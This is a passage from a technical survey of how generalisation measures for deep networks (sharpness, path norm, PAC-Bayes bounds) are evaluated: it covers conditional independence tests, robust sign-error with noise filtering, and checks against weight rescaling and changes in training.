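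On MNIST, 20 of the 24 tests showed no significant link at the 5% level. This fits the graph in which the learning rate and batch size change both the dimension and the gap. Tan and colleagues treat a p-value above 0.05 as a sign of independence, but with only ten networks at each setting, the tests could miss a weak link. They also computed partial correlations, which use regression to remove the effect of the learning rate and then correlate what is left. This time, for the seven-layer network on MNIST, the loss-based version kept a significant positive correlation at all six batch sizes. The tests may disagree because a regression that removes only a straight-line effect can leave some of the learning rate's influence behind.

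On the housing data, 20 of the 24 mutual information tests did find a link, but the partial correlations, which show its direction, give little support to the theory. Twelve of the 24 partial correlations were significant, and ten of those were negative, meaning that a higher dimension went with a smaller gap, whereas the theory predicts a larger one.

### A predictor that does not affect what it predicts

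A measure could pass even a perfect version of the test, with every hyperparameter fixed and plenty of seeds, without affecting generalisation. Dziugaite and colleagues show why with the example of the support vector machine, the linear classifier mentioned earlier.

The classifier assigns an input $x$ to one of two classes by the sign of $\langle w, x \rangle$, where $w$ is a weight vector. Given training examples $x_i$ with labels $y_i$ of +1 or −1, the training rule picks

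$$w_S = \arg\min_w \|w\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_i \langle w, x_i \rangle \ge 1 \text{ for all } i.$$

Suppose that all inputs have length at most $\rho$ and that some vector $w_*$ satisfies the constraint for every example the source could produce, not only those in the training set. Then, with high probability, the risk (the chance of misclassifying a new example) is at most of order

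$$\frac{\rho \|w_*\|}{n}$$

for $n$ training examples, ignoring logarithmic factors. Here $1/\|w_*\|$ is the distance from the boundary to the closest possible example, so the bound is small when the classes are well separated.

Since $w_*$ is unknown in practice, one can instead use the length of the learned vector, which gives a similar bound of order $\rho\|w_S\|/n$. This bound can track the risk well across datasets, because when the classes lie close together, the rule needs a longer vector to meet the constraint and the task is also harder.

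Rescaling the vector after training changes the bound but not the risk, because the sign of $\langle w_S, x \rangle$ stays the same for every input. If a researcher halves the vector, the formula gives half the value and may fall below the true risk, so it is no longer a valid bound.

In the corresponding graph, the data are a common cause of the vector's length and the risk. Because the data are not a hyperparameter, training sets drawn with different seeds can produce a correlation between length and risk even when every hyperparameter is fixed. A conditional independence test that conditions on the hyperparameters would therefore keep the link between the two.

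Dziugaite and colleagues argue that the norm can still be useful, because an explanation may work only under some conditions, and demanding a causal measure could rule out measures that predict well under ordinary training. For example, when a linear classifier has far more training examples than input dimensions, its VC dimension alone explains why it generalises, regardless of the details of the training rule. If the number of dimensions grows and the classifier keeps generalising equally well, VC dimension cannot explain this but the margin can. They therefore look for measures that predict well across a specified family of experiments, and do not claim to identify causes.

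### Explaining generalisation and improving it

An effective penalty need not explain generalisation. Cheng and colleagues distinguish between whether penalising a quantity during training helps in a particular setting and whether a smaller value goes with better generalisation across many trained networks. They do expect a quantity that explains generalisation to be a promising penalty, although perhaps not the best one in every case.

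In the grid of Jiang and colleagues, stronger weight decay usually gave a smaller generalisation gap. If the size of the weights explains this effect, the parameter norm should predict the gap among networks that differ only in weight decay. It scored just 0.124 on those comparisons, and its overall Ψ was 0.052. These scores call for some caution because the researchers measured the norm after merging each batch normalisation step into the layer before it, so it is not exactly the quantity that training penalised.

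The newer sweeps of Cheng and colleagues show that a quantity can work within one architecture and fail across several. When they paired the parameter norm with a form of sharpness based on large perturbations, the Pareto contradiction rate was 3–6% within each of four single-architecture CIFAR-10 sweeps and 29.9% when they pooled the four. A norm penalty only has to help one architecture at a time, because training never compares the norms of different architectures, but an explanation of why architectures generalise differently has to compare them.

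Sharpness has a similar problem. Mason-Williams and colleagues trained networks on artificial two-class problems and found that tightening the boundary between the classes can make the solution sharper even when the network generalises perfectly. They conclude that sharpness depends on the function a network has to learn. This makes sharpness a poor way to compare networks that have learned different functions, though a method that seeks flat solutions may still help on a given task.

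### Intervening on a measure

The most direct way to find out whether a measure affects generalisation is to change the measure, keep everything else the same and see whether the generalisation gap changes. This rules out any common cause, known or unknown, because the researcher, rather than the hyperparameters or the data, sets the measure's value.

A researcher can change a generalisation measure only indirectly, by changing the weights or the training procedure, because the measure results from the data, the architecture and the whole training run. Jiang and colleagues could not set a measure to a chosen value, so they compared pairs of networks and used the signs of the differences between them.

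There are also many ways to change sharpness. A network with a million weights has countless nearby networks with half its sharpness. Some make the same predictions as the original, as when a researcher rescales its layers, and others make very different ones. The effect of halving sharpness on the generalisation gap depends on which of these networks the researcher chooses, so one intervention that changes both sharpness and the gap is weak evidence about sharpness in general. The evidence would be stronger if the gap followed sharpness across several unrelated methods of lowering it, with all networks trained to the same loss.

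Dziugaite and colleagues suggest intervening on the path the weights take during training, which could help separate the training method's bias toward some solutions from other influences. They leave this to future work.

*Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) gives an example of such an experiment and its difficulties. It concerns grokking, in which a network fits its training data early but generalises only much later. During training, the researchers mixed the internal representations of different examples in each batch, while preserving or rescaling the size of the weights. Generalisation came later than it did without the mixing.

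Controlling the size of the weights rules it out as the explanation for the delay. But the mixing may also have altered the gradients, the running averages the optimiser uses to scale its steps, or the network's attention mechanism, and the researchers did not measure these side effects. They first called their evidence "causal" and later changed the word to "interventional". They write that a fully causal claim would need randomised perturbations and explicit control of everything else that changes in training.

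An easier test is to change the generalisation gap in a way the sweep did not include and check whether the measure changes as predicted. Tan and colleagues trained networks on random labels until they had memorised them, then trained them on the true labels starting from those weights. These networks generalised worse than networks that started from ordinary random weights. For a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and a five-layer network on MNIST, both versions of the fractal dimension were lower for the networks that generalised worse, contrary to the theory. For AlexNet, a larger convolutional network, both were higher, as the theory predicts.

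This check is better at rejecting a measure than at confirming one. The two failures show that the dimension does not capture at least one cause of poor generalisation. The success on AlexNet might mean that a higher dimension makes networks generalise worse, or only that the bad starting point raised the dimension and the generalisation gap separately.

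## Looking at the worst case and removing noise

A measure with a good average score can still fail every time one particular setting changes, for example when a network goes from two blocks to three. Dziugaite and colleagues count such a failure against the measure. They hold that a theory is "as strong as its weakest part" and should make reasonable predictions in every experiment it claims to cover. Scoring a measure by its worst result is an idea from distributional robustness, a branch of statistics that rates a predictor by its largest error across a chosen family of situations.

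The scope of the claim depends on the choice of family. For example, the length of a support vector machine's weight vector fails in a family that includes rescaling after training but may pass in one without it. Dziugaite and colleagues use a family that contains only ordinary training runs, at every pair of settings in their grid that differ in one hyperparameter.

### Sign-error and robust sign-error

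Each such pair of settings is an environment, written $e$. To draw a sample from it, the researcher trains one network at each setting with random seeds. Let $C$ and $G$ be the measure and the generalisation gap of the first network, and $C'$ and $G'$ those of the second. The sign-error of the measure in that environment is

$$\mathrm{SE}(e, C) = \frac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[1 - \operatorname{sign}(G' - G)\,\operatorname{sign}(C' - C)\right]$$

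where the average runs over the seeds. Two networks contribute 0 if the measure orders them correctly, 1 if it orders them wrongly and 1/2 if there is a tie. A coin flip would score 0.5. The robust sign-error over a family $\mathcal{F}$ of environments is the largest sign-error in the family:

$$\max_{e \in \mathcal{F}} \mathrm{SE}(e, C).$$

A score of Ψ corresponds to an average sign-error of (1 − Ψ)/2, so the average sign-error gives roughly the same information as Ψ. Jiang and colleagues' best measure, with a Ψ of 0.516, has an average sign-error of about 0.24.

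The nine-network grid used earlier, with three depths and three learning rates, contains 18 environments. In nine of them only the depth changes, and in the other nine only the learning rate does. The first example measure falls with depth, as the gap does, but rises with the learning rate while the gap falls. The second measure falls with both. If the seed made no difference, the sign-errors would be:

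| | First measure | Second measure |
|---|---|---|
| Nine depth environments | 0 in each | 0 in each |
| Nine learning-rate environments | 1 in each | 0 in each |
| Mean sign-error | 0.5 | 0 |
| Robust sign-error | 1 | 0 |

The first measure has the same mean as a coin flip, but sorting the environments by hyperparameter shows that all its failures occur in environments where the learning rate varies. The second measure has a perfect robust sign-error even though it misranks nine of the 36 pairs of networks, because those nine pairs differ in both settings and so belong to no environment. Ψ also leaves out such pairs.

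### Why small differences have no reliable sign

A measure can only predict the direction of a change in generalisation if there is a change. Researchers estimate the gap from a limited number of test images, so two networks with equal true error will almost always get different test errors. For a network with a true error of 10% and 10,000 test images, the standard error of the estimate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{10{,}000}} = 0.003,$$

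or 0.3 points. If two such networks faced separate sets of test images, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.42 points. A true difference of 0.2 points would then appear with the wrong sign about a third of the time.

Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, measured how much of the difference between runs is noise of this kind. He trained a residual network on CIFAR-10 60,000 times with identical hyperparameters, changing only the seed. After 64 epochs, the average accuracy was 94.42% with a standard deviation of 0.15 points, but the best run beat the worst by 1.4 points. To test whether the best networks were really better, Jordan split the test set in half. The quarter of the runs that did best on the first half were only 0.02 points better than average on the second half. He estimated that the variance in true error was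 20 times smaller than the variance in test error, which puts the standard deviation of true error at about 0.03 points.

Most of the noise comes from borderline images, which some runs classify correctly and others do not. If $\varepsilon_i$ is the share of runs that get image $i$ wrong, and errors on different images are independent, the variance of the test error across seeds is

$$\frac{1}{n^2} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \varepsilon_i (1 - \varepsilon_i).$$

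This predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, close to the 0.149 that Jordan observed. Images that every run gets right add nothing to the sum, so changing only the seed produces less noise than the standard error for a network of this accuracy, about 0.23 points. The result applies to fully trained networks. After four epochs, the standard deviation was 0.56 points, while independent errors would give 0.22, so some of those runs were probably better than others on new images too. Jordan also found large real differences between runs when training was unstable and when the test images came from a different source than the training images.

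No generalisation measure could predict which of two equally good networks will score higher on a test set. Every measure therefore has an expected sign-error of 0.5 in environments without a real difference, and including many such environments makes good and bad measures look alike. Suppose that 92% of the width environments contain only noise. A measure that was right about every real difference would then have a mean sign-error of 0.46 along width, and one that was wrong about every real difference would have 0.54.

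Jiang and colleagues used their noisy oracle to show how well a measure could do at a given level of noise, but they still counted the noisy pairs when scoring each measure. Dziugaite and colleagues removed those pairs.

### How the noise filter works

With ten seeds at each setting, every environment has 100 pairs of networks. The filter weights each pair according to how sure we can be about which network generalises better.

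Let $\hat{G}$ and $\hat{G}'$ be the two estimated gaps, each based on $m$ test images, and let $\epsilon = |\hat{G} - \hat{G}'|/2$ be half the distance between them. If each estimate is less than $\epsilon$ away from its true value, the true gaps must be in the same order as the estimates. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of $m$ independent samples can stray from its expected value, puts the probability of a larger error at no more than $2e^{-2m\epsilon^2}$ for each network. The order is therefore right with a probability of at least

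$$\chi = \left(1 - 2e^{-2m\epsilon^2}\right)^2$$

and the weight of the pair is

$$\kappa = \max(0,\ \chi - 0.5).$$

A pair is supposed to count only if the guaranteed probability exceeds one half. But the formula as printed does something else when the two gaps are very close. If they are identical, $\epsilon$ is 0, the bracket is 1 − 2 = −1, its square is 1 and the weight is 0.5, the highest weight any pair can have. Nakai and colleagues reprint the formula in the same form. The bracket is a lower limit on a probability, so a negative value carries no information and has to become zero before the squaring. With 10,000 test images, the two versions give these weights:

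| Difference between the gaps | Weight as printed | Weight with the bracket cut off at zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.5 points | 0.09 | 0 |
| 1 point | 0 | 0 |
| 2 points | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 3 points | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| 4 points | 0.50 | 0.50 |

With the cut-off, differences below 1.96 points get no weight. The published results fit this version better than the printed formula. Networks of different widths had nearly equal gaps in most environments. The printed formula would have given many of those pairs a high weight and kept the environments, but Dziugaite and colleagues discarded most of them. Their code and data are public, so anyone reusing the filter can check which version they used.

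A measure's sign-error in an environment is then the weighted share of pairs it orders wrongly. Suppose a measure wrongly orders two pairs whose gaps differ by 0.5 and 2 points, and correctly orders a third whose gaps differ by 4 points. Its sign-error is 0.67 without weights and 0.03/(0.03 + 0.50), or about 0.06, with them.

Some environments have few pairs left after this step, so Dziugaite and colleagues also compute an effective sample size from the weights of the 100 pairs:

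$$\frac{(\kappa_1 + \kappa_2 + \dots + \kappa_{100})^2}{\kappa_1^2 + \kappa_2^2 + \dots + \kappa_{100}^2}.$$

If $k$ pairs have equal weight and the rest have none, this is $k$. They drop every environment where it is below 12.

The filter is stricter than the noise requires. At an error of 10%, a gap difference of 1.96 points is more than four times the standard error of the difference, and a true difference of 0.7 points would show the right sign about 95% of the time. Hoeffding's inequality has to hold for any error rate, so its bound doesn't tighten when the error is low. The filter also tests each pair of runs separately, which wastes much of the information in ten seeds. With the seed noise that Jordan measured, the difference between two averages of ten runs would have a standard deviation of only 0.07 points. Averaging would still leave the noise from using a single test set, but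 it would let many smaller differences through. With the current filter, the results apply only to changes in the gap of about two points or more.

In another respect the filter is too lenient, because the 100 pairs come from only 20 runs and so are not independent. If two of the ten networks at one setting happen to have gaps three points larger than all ten at the other, they supply 20 pairs of equal weight, and the environment passes the filter because of two odd runs.

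### What the 24 measures got wrong

The grid of 1,000 settings contains 8,000 pairs that differ in one hyperparameter: 2,000 each for learning rate, depth and width, 1,500 for training-set size and 500 for the dataset. Dziugaite and colleagues report 4,000 width environments and 1.6 million pairs of networks. Both numbers would fit if they counted each pair of settings in both orders, giving 16,000 environments with 100 pairs of networks each. Swapping the order flips both signs and leaves the sign-error unchanged, so the double counting would not affect the results.

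They tested 24 measures, most of them taken from the earlier study and all divided by the square root of the number of training images. Each measure had at least one environment in which it predicted the wrong direction for every pair of seeds that counted, so its robust sign-error is 1, the worst possible value. They then looked at each hyperparameter separately.

Most measures correctly predicted that more training data gives a smaller gap. Their formulas favour this prediction because they divide by the square root of the number of training images. Going from 6,250 to 50,000 images divides a measure by √8, or about 2.8, so it falls unless the rest of the formula grows by more than that. In some environments, a few measures based on the Frobenius norms of the layers did rise with the amount of data, mostly in networks with two blocks and the smallest width.

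The built-in prediction can also inflate a measure's average score. One referee of the version that Dziugaite and colleagues submitted noted that the number of parameters was the best measure on average. The parameter count does not change with the learning rate, but once it is divided by the square root of the training-set size, it correctly predicts the direction of change whenever more data reduces the generalisation gap.

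For changes in depth, every measure had a robust sign-error of 1, and many failed in most environments. A few measures from PAC-Bayes theory did better. One of them is based on how much random noise, scaled to the size of each weight, can be added to a network's weights before its training error reaches 10%. It worked well for the change from three blocks to four, much worse from three to six, and failed completely from four to five. No environment passed the filter for the change from five to six. Nearly all of this measure's failures were on CIFAR-10, where the smaller networks overfitted badly.

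On SVHN alone, some measures predicted the effect of depth perfectly, including the path norm, which adds up the squared weights along all paths from input to output. Another PAC-Bayes measure, which combines tolerance to noise with the size of the weights, had a sign-error above 0.01 in only ten depth environments. All ten involved networks of 350 or 400 channels trained on 6,250 images at one of the two lowest learning rates. An average would have hidden this pattern, which researchers can investigate by, for example, studying how small datasets and slow training affect the weights of wide networks.

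For width, 328 of 4,000 environments passed the filter, and all the measures had a robust sign-error close to 1 in them. The referees suggested testing a broader range of widths, which would produce larger differences.

**Learning rate.** Norm-based measures did better than the others here. Jiang and colleagues had found the reverse on CIFAR-10. Among networks that differed only in learning rate, their best sharpness measure scored 0.762, the path norm 0.049, and the weights' distance from their starting values −0.718. The two grids share only one SGD learning rate, and two thirds of the networks in the earlier grid used other optimisers, so neither result establishes a general rule about learning rates.

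Dziugaite and colleagues also asked whether the measures could predict the size of the gap. For each measure $C$, they fitted one line, $aC + b$ with $a \ge 0$, that minimised the mean squared error in the worst of the 1,000 settings. Many measures beat a constant prediction, and the best were again the path norm and the PAC-Bayes measures based on tolerance to noise. The measures had very similar average errors but differed more in their worst-case errors. However, every measure includes the training-set size, which may explain part of the advantage over a constant, so a formula that used only the training-set size would have been a better baseline.

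### Why the two studies disagree about depth

On CIFAR-10, Dziugaite and colleagues found no measure that predicted the effect of depth much better than a coin flip on average. Jiang and colleagues had found several that were almost always right:

| Ranking of CIFAR-10 networks that differ only in depth | Score | Share of wrong comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Deeper networks first | 0.909 | 5% |
| Path norm | 0.934 | 3% |
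| PAC-Bayes measure with noise scaled to the weights | 0.896 | 5% |
| Sharpness bound | 0.816 | 9% |
| Spectral bound | −0.908 | 95% |
| Number of parameters | −0.909 | 95% |

This comparison is between averages, so the switch to the worst case cannot explain the difference. Dziugaite and colleagues give three general reasons why their averages differ from the earlier ones: they pooled two datasets, removed noise, and trained a different population of networks.

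Neither pooling datasets nor noise explains the disagreement over depth. The disagreement remained when Dziugaite and colleagues analysed CIFAR-10 alone. Noise pulls scores towards zero, yet the study that left the noise in has scores further from zero. When Dziugaite and colleagues repeated their analysis without the noise filter, the mean sign-errors of many measures got worse, as expected, while the maximum hardly changed.

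The remaining difference is in the networks. Each step in the earlier grid doubled the depth, whereas the later grid added one block at a time. Two thirds of the earlier networks used dropout and most used weight decay, while the later ones used neither. The table suggests why these differences could matter so much. In the earlier grid, the deeper network had the smaller gap in about 95% of comparisons. The parameter count always rises with depth, and it scored −0.909. Any measure that always fell as depth rose would have scored 0.909, whatever the reason for its fall. If the effect of depth varies more from setting to setting in networks without regularisation, a measure that merely follows depth would be right about half the time there, as the measures in the later study were.

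This explanation is plausible, but these results don't test it. An easy first check would be to score the earlier networks that had no dropout separately. The stopping rule may also have contributed. In the earlier grid, the leftover differences in loss scored 0.390 along depth. Dziugaite and colleagues controlled the loss more tightly by computing it on the whole training set. Leftover differences of that size could explain part of a score of 0.9, but not most of it.

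In both studies, the path norm and the PAC-Bayes measures based on tolerance to noise do well on average, and the measures built on spectral norms do poorly.

### Whether the worst case is too harsh

A single bad environment among thousands is enough to give a measure the worst possible score. Consider two hypothetical measures:

| | Sign-error by environment | Mean | 90th percentile | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
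| Measure A | 0 in 95% of environments, 1 in the other 5% | 0.05 | 0 | 1 |
| Measure B | 0.4 in every environment | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

B ranks above A on robust sign-error, even though B is barely better than guessing. Most researchers would rather have A and find out what goes wrong in the remaining 5%.

One referee found the case for the worst-case score "only poetically justified" and wanted a formal argument that it is better than an average. Another pointed out that the result depends on how fine the grid is, so a study with only two widths might reach a different verdict. In their reply, published by NeurIPS, the conference that accepted the paper, the researchers say the result should depend on the grid, because changing the set of environments changes the scope of the theory under test. They add that an average only seems more stable because it hides this change.

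The reply is right about scope, but it does not account for chance. A maximum can only grow as a researcher adds environments, and some extreme results will be accidents. Accidents are more likely in environments with fewer runs. Suppose a measure does not respond at all to a change of setting, so its values are in random order. The chance that all ten values at one setting fall on the wrong side of all ten at the other is 1 in 184,756, which is negligible even across 8,000 environments. But if the filter leaves only two unusual runs to compare with the ten at the other setting, the chance of getting every pair wrong is 1 in 66. We would expect a few complete failures from luck alone among several hundred such environments. Requiring a minimum number of separate runs on each side would make the worst case more trustworthy.

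Dziugaite and colleagues plot the whole distribution of sign-errors for each measure and mark the mean, the 90th percentile and the maximum. Nakai and colleagues do the same for corrupted images. A 90th percentile of 0.1 means that the sign-error is at most 0.1 in nine out of ten environments. On SVHN alone, every measure still has a maximum of 1, but many have a 90th percentile much closer to zero than in the pooled data. The 90th percentile summarises many environments better than the maximum does, but it depends on how many environments each hyperparameter contributes. A measure that failed in every width environment could still have a low 90th percentile, because so few of those environments passed the filter.

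The other compromise is to take the worst case within smaller families, such as all depth environments on SVHN. A measure that fails overall can then still support a narrower claim that further experiments can test. One such claim is that the path norm predicts the effect of depth on SVHN for networks of this design without dropout. Testing it requires new runs, because searching through 24 measures and dozens of sub-families after seeing the results will turn up some successes by luck.

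Dziugaite and colleagues also ran a weaker form of the test, in which they merged all the environments with the same change, such as every change from two blocks to three, whatever the other settings. This puts the 8,000 pairs of settings into only 37 groups, and the maximum sign-error of some measures drops well below 1. Those measures usually predict the direction of each change correctly and fail only at particular values of the other hyperparameters. That is useful for someone choosing a depth, but it is not enough for a theory meant to explain each individual case.

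Neither the worst case nor the percentile accounts for how far a measure moves. Zhang and Louis observe that large sweeps have often compared measures only by the sign of the change. A measure that rises a thousandfold when the gap grows by three points gets the same perfect sign-error as one that rises slightly. The filter makes this worse by discarding the environments in which generalisation hardly changes, including more than 90% of those for width. A measure that explains generalisation should hardly change there either, but the sign-error cannot test this.

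## Checking that a measure stays still when generalisation does

A researcher can change the network or its training in a way that barely affects generalisation, then see how much the measure changes.

The test is strictest when the change leaves every prediction the same, because the generalisation gap then cannot have moved. Two networks with similar test errors may still compute different functions, so a difference in the measure could reflect a real difference between them.

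### Rescaling a network without changing its predictions

Many networks use the ReLU activation, which leaves positive inputs unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Multiplying its input by a positive number α multiplies its output by α. So multiplying one layer's weights by α and dividing the next layer's by α, as in the earlier example with 10, doesn't change the network's predictions.

The smallest example is a network with two weights, $a$ and $b$, and output $b\max(ax, 0)$. Suppose the only training point has input 1 and target 1, and the loss is the squared error. Any positive $a$ and $b$ with $ab = 1$ fit it perfectly, and the largest curvature of the loss at those weights is $2(a^2+b^2)$.

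| | a = 1, b = 1 | a = 10, b = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Output for an input of 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sum of squared weights | 2 | 100.01 |
| Largest curvature | 4 | 200.02 |
| Largest curvature, with changes measured relative to each weight's size | 4 | 4 |
| Squared path norm, $a^2b^2$ | 1 | 1 |

*Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh et al., 2017) shows that the same trick works in any ReLU network. The trick divides the curvature along the first layer's weights by α² and multiplies the curvature along the next layer's by α². Unless the loss is completely flat around a solution, this can make the curvature there arbitrarily large without changing any predictions, so whichever of two networks generalises better can be made the sharper one.

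The sharpness that Keskar and colleagues used, the highest loss within a small region around the weights, has the same weakness. If the first layer's weights are small enough, the region includes the point where they are all zero, and the loss there is at least that of the best constant prediction. The region grows with the size of each weight, but it also includes a fixed allowance, so it still reaches zero. Dinh and colleagues could not find a similar flaw when the search covers only a random subspace of the weights. Another measure, the volume of the connected region in which the loss stays low, is infinite for every solution of this kind, so it cannot rank them.

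These results show that raw sharpness cannot be what makes a network generalise, though it may still correlate with generalisation among trained networks, since training does not rescale layers arbitrarily. They also suggest checking a measure without new training runs by rescaling a trained network's layers by random factors that leave its outputs unchanged and recomputing the measure.

### Preparing the weights before measuring them

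Batch normalisation adds another arbitrary scale. After training, it turns a layer's output $z = Wx + b$ into $\gamma(z-\mu)/\sigma + \beta$, where μ and σ are a stored mean and standard deviation and γ and β are learned. If a researcher doubles $W$ and $b$, μ and σ double as well and the result is the same, so the size of $W$ means little. Folding the normalisation into the layer, as Jiang and colleagues did, replaces the two steps with one layer that has weights and offset

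$$W' = \frac{\gamma}{\sigma}W, \qquad b' = \frac{\gamma(b-\mu)}{\sigma} + \beta.$$

Doubling the original weights leaves $W'$ unchanged. Folding does not remove the freedom to rescale one layer against the next, because one can still multiply γ and β by α and divide the following layer's weights by α. That requires a second step, which is to scale the perturbations to the size of the weights. One version of this adaptive sharpness is

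$$\max_{|\delta_i| \le \rho|w_i|} L(w+\delta) - L(w),$$

where $L$ is the training loss and each weight $w_i$ may move by at most a fraction ρ of its own size. If a layer's weights are ten times larger, they may move ten times as far, so the search covers the same functions. Andriushchenko and colleagues show that this version is unaffected by both kinds of rescaling in residual networks. It also handles the corresponding rescalings in vision transformers, although only approximately where the activation is a smoothed form of ReLU.

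The scale of the network's outputs needs separate treatment. Once a network classifies every training image correctly, scaling up its output layer's parameters lowers the cross-entropy and eventually the sharpness, without changing any predicted class. Andriushchenko and colleagues corrected for this by dividing each image's class scores by their standard deviation.

A measure that passes all these checks can still be the wrong one for a given problem. Andriushchenko and colleagues illustrate this with a linear model whose coefficients β are products of two weights. With a suitable scaling, average-case sharpness equals the sum of the absolute coefficients and worst-case sharpness equals the largest, and neither changes when the weights are rescaled. The sum is a good guide to generalisation when most of the true coefficients are zero, while the maximum is better suited to problems where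 they are all of similar size. Among 200 such models trained on a problem where most true coefficients were zero, average-case sharpness had a tau of about 0.8 with test loss, and the two measures could rank models in opposite orders.

### Training changes that move the path norm

Rescaling a network's layers does not change the path norm, so Zhang and Louis chose it for a harder test. They trained ResNet-50, a 50-layer residual network, on between 100 and 50,000 Fashion-MNIST images, and changed only the optimiser or the learning rate. They report that these changes barely affected test error.

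| Optimiser | Learning rate | Path norm as the training set grows |
|---|---|---|
| SGD with momentum | 0.01 | starts near 100,000 and falls steadily |
| Adam | 0.01 | near 0.1, changes direction |
| Adam | 0.001 | starts between 100,000 and 1,000,000, then falls by four orders of magnitude |

Results for the same architecture trained on 10,000 MNIST images give exact figures. Zhang and Louis selected the saved network by either cross-entropy or accuracy:

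| Optimiser | Selected by | Test error | Path norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD with momentum | cross-entropy | 2.2% | 2,980 |
| SGD with momentum | accuracy | 2.5% | 2,973 |
| Adam | cross-entropy | 1.6% | 0.173 |
| Adam | accuracy | 1.4% | 0.022 |

With either selection rule, the network trained with Adam has lower error and a lower path norm, so a score based on signs would count the comparison as a success. But with cross-entropy selection, the path norms differ by a factor of 17,000 while the errors differ by 0.6 points.

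The learning rate can also reverse the trend in a measure. Zhang and Louis corrupted a growing share of the labels in a two-class version of Fashion-MNIST and trained with SGD. At a learning rate of 0.001, the path norm fell as the corruption increased. At 0.1, it was far smaller, but it rose with corruption. A researcher who tested the path norm on random labels could therefore reach opposite conclusions at different learning rates.

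The path norm can also keep changing after the network has fitted all its training images. In another ResNet-50 experiment on Fashion-MNIST, with a learning rate of 0.01, the SGD run reached 100% training accuracy after about 27 epochs, and its path norm then slowly declined. The Adam run took about 114 epochs, and its path norm was still rising afterwards. A likely reason is that the cross-entropy loss keeps falling as the outputs grow, and Adam tends to amplify this growth. Stopping every run at the same loss, as the large sweeps did, limits this drift.

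It is debatable whether a different optimiser or a tenfold change in learning rate counts as a small change, because both can lead training to a different solution. Zhang and Louis suggest that this happens, and compare it to linear regression with more coefficients than examples, where many solutions fit the data perfectly. The $\ell_r$ norm of the coefficients is the $r$-th root of the sum of their absolute values raised to the power $r$. If training picks the solution with the smallest $\ell_p$ norm, for $p$ between 1 and 2, the $\ell_r$ norm of that solution keeps changing with more data when $r < 2(p-1)$ and levels off when $r > 2(p-1)$. The $\ell_{1.5}$ norm therefore levels off if $p = 1.5$ and keeps changing if $p = 2$. If deep networks behave similarly, the path norm reflects a real property of the solution, but one that has little to do with test error.

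### Inflating the weights with a growing learning rate

Zhang and Louis also have a version of the test in which the predictions provably stay the same throughout training. It uses a scale-invariant network, whose outputs do not change when someone multiplies all its trainable weights θ by a positive number $c$. In such a network, the gradient at $c\theta$ is $1/c$ times the gradient at θ. If the weights are $c$ times larger and the learning rate η is $c^2$ times larger, one step of gradient descent gives

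$$c\theta - c^2\eta\cdot\frac{1}{c}\nabla L(\theta) = c\left(\theta - \eta\nabla L(\theta)\right),$$

which is $c$ times the result of the original step. The two networks still make the same predictions.

Zhang and Louis prove that two ways of training with momentum and weight decay are exactly equivalent. One keeps the learning rate and weight decay fixed. The other multiplies the learning rate by $\alpha^{-2}$ at every step, for an $\alpha$ slightly below 1, and shrinks the weight decay on a matching schedule. After $t$ steps, the second network's weights are $\alpha^{-t}$ times as large as the first's. With a starting learning rate of 0.1, momentum of 0.9 and weight decay of 0.0005, $\alpha$ can be anything from about 0.9995 up to 1. If $\alpha$ is 0.9999, then after 50,000 steps the weights are about 150 times as large and the learning rate about 22,000 times as large, yet both networks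 have made identical predictions at every step.

Zhang and Louis trained a fully connected network on MNIST with normalisation after each hidden layer and a frozen output layer. As they made the learning rate grow faster, the path norm and the PAC-Bayes measures rose by many orders of magnitude, while test error barely changed.

With batch normalisation, the preparation described above would prevent this. The larger weights come with proportionally larger σ, so folding gives both runs the same weights and therefore the same measures. The experiment is a strong argument against measuring raw weights, but it does not explain why path norm varies so much between SGD and Adam, whose solutions may really differ.

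### A score for instability

To compare many measures, Zhang and Louis define the conditional measure spread. It takes all pairs of runs $r$ and $s$ with the same dataset and architecture whose test errors differ by at most a set tolerance, such as one percentage point, and computes

$$\text{CMS} = \operatorname{median}\left|\ln C_r - \ln C_s\right|$$

where $C$ is the measure. A score of 0 means that the measure does not vary among networks with nearly equal error, and $e^{\text{CMS}}$ is the typical ratio between two such values. A related score, the excess spread, subtracts the median for pairs that differ only in seed from the median for pairs that differ in hyperparameters.

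They computed both scores for three architectures on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, with seven learning rates, two optimisers, two stopping rules and eight seeds. These are the medians over the six combinations, for a tolerance of one point:

| Measure | CMS | Typical ratio at nearly equal error |
|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0 | 1 |
| PAC-Bayes, noise scaled to each weight | 0.084 | 1.09 |
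| Inverse margin | 0.207 | 1.23 |
| PAC-Bayes, equal noise on all weights | 0.516 | 1.68 |
| Parameter norm | 0.895 | 2.4 |
| Path norm | 1.073 | 2.9 |
| Distance from starting weights | 1.405 | 4.1 |
| Product of spectral norms | 65.5 | about 10<sup>28</sup> |

The path norm's typical ratio is 2.9, far below the 17,000-fold difference on MNIST, which is an extreme case. Its excess spread is about 1.2, so most of the variation comes from hyperparameters rather than seeds. The product of spectral norms varies so much because it multiplies one norm per layer. If each layer's norm triples, the product in a 50-layer network rises by a factor of about 10<sup>24</sup>.

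The score gives a perfect result to any measure that never changes, such as the number of parameters, and Zhang and Louis acknowledge that stability is necessary but not sufficient. The score also depends on how the measure is written, since squaring a measure doubles its spread but leaves the ranking of networks unchanged. A better comparison would divide the spread by how much the measure varies between networks whose errors clearly differ. The published data from Dziugaite and colleagues would allow this without new training, because they include many pairs of networks with similar errors and many with clearly different errors.

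### Measures that miss a change in the data

A measure can look stable because it responds to very little. The PAC-Bayes measure with equal noise on all weights is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\sqrt{\frac{\|w\|^2}{4\sigma^2} + \ln\frac{n}{\delta} + 10},$$

where $n$ is the number of training examples, σ here is how much random noise the weights tolerate, and δ is the allowed probability that the bound fails. The data affect it only through $n$, the length of the weight vector $w$ and the noise tolerance. When Zhang and Louis trained ResNet-50 on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 with the same hyperparameters, the measure had nearly the same value for all three and fell at nearly the same rate with more data. The test errors differed clearly, and error fell fastest on MNIST and slowest on CIFAR-10.

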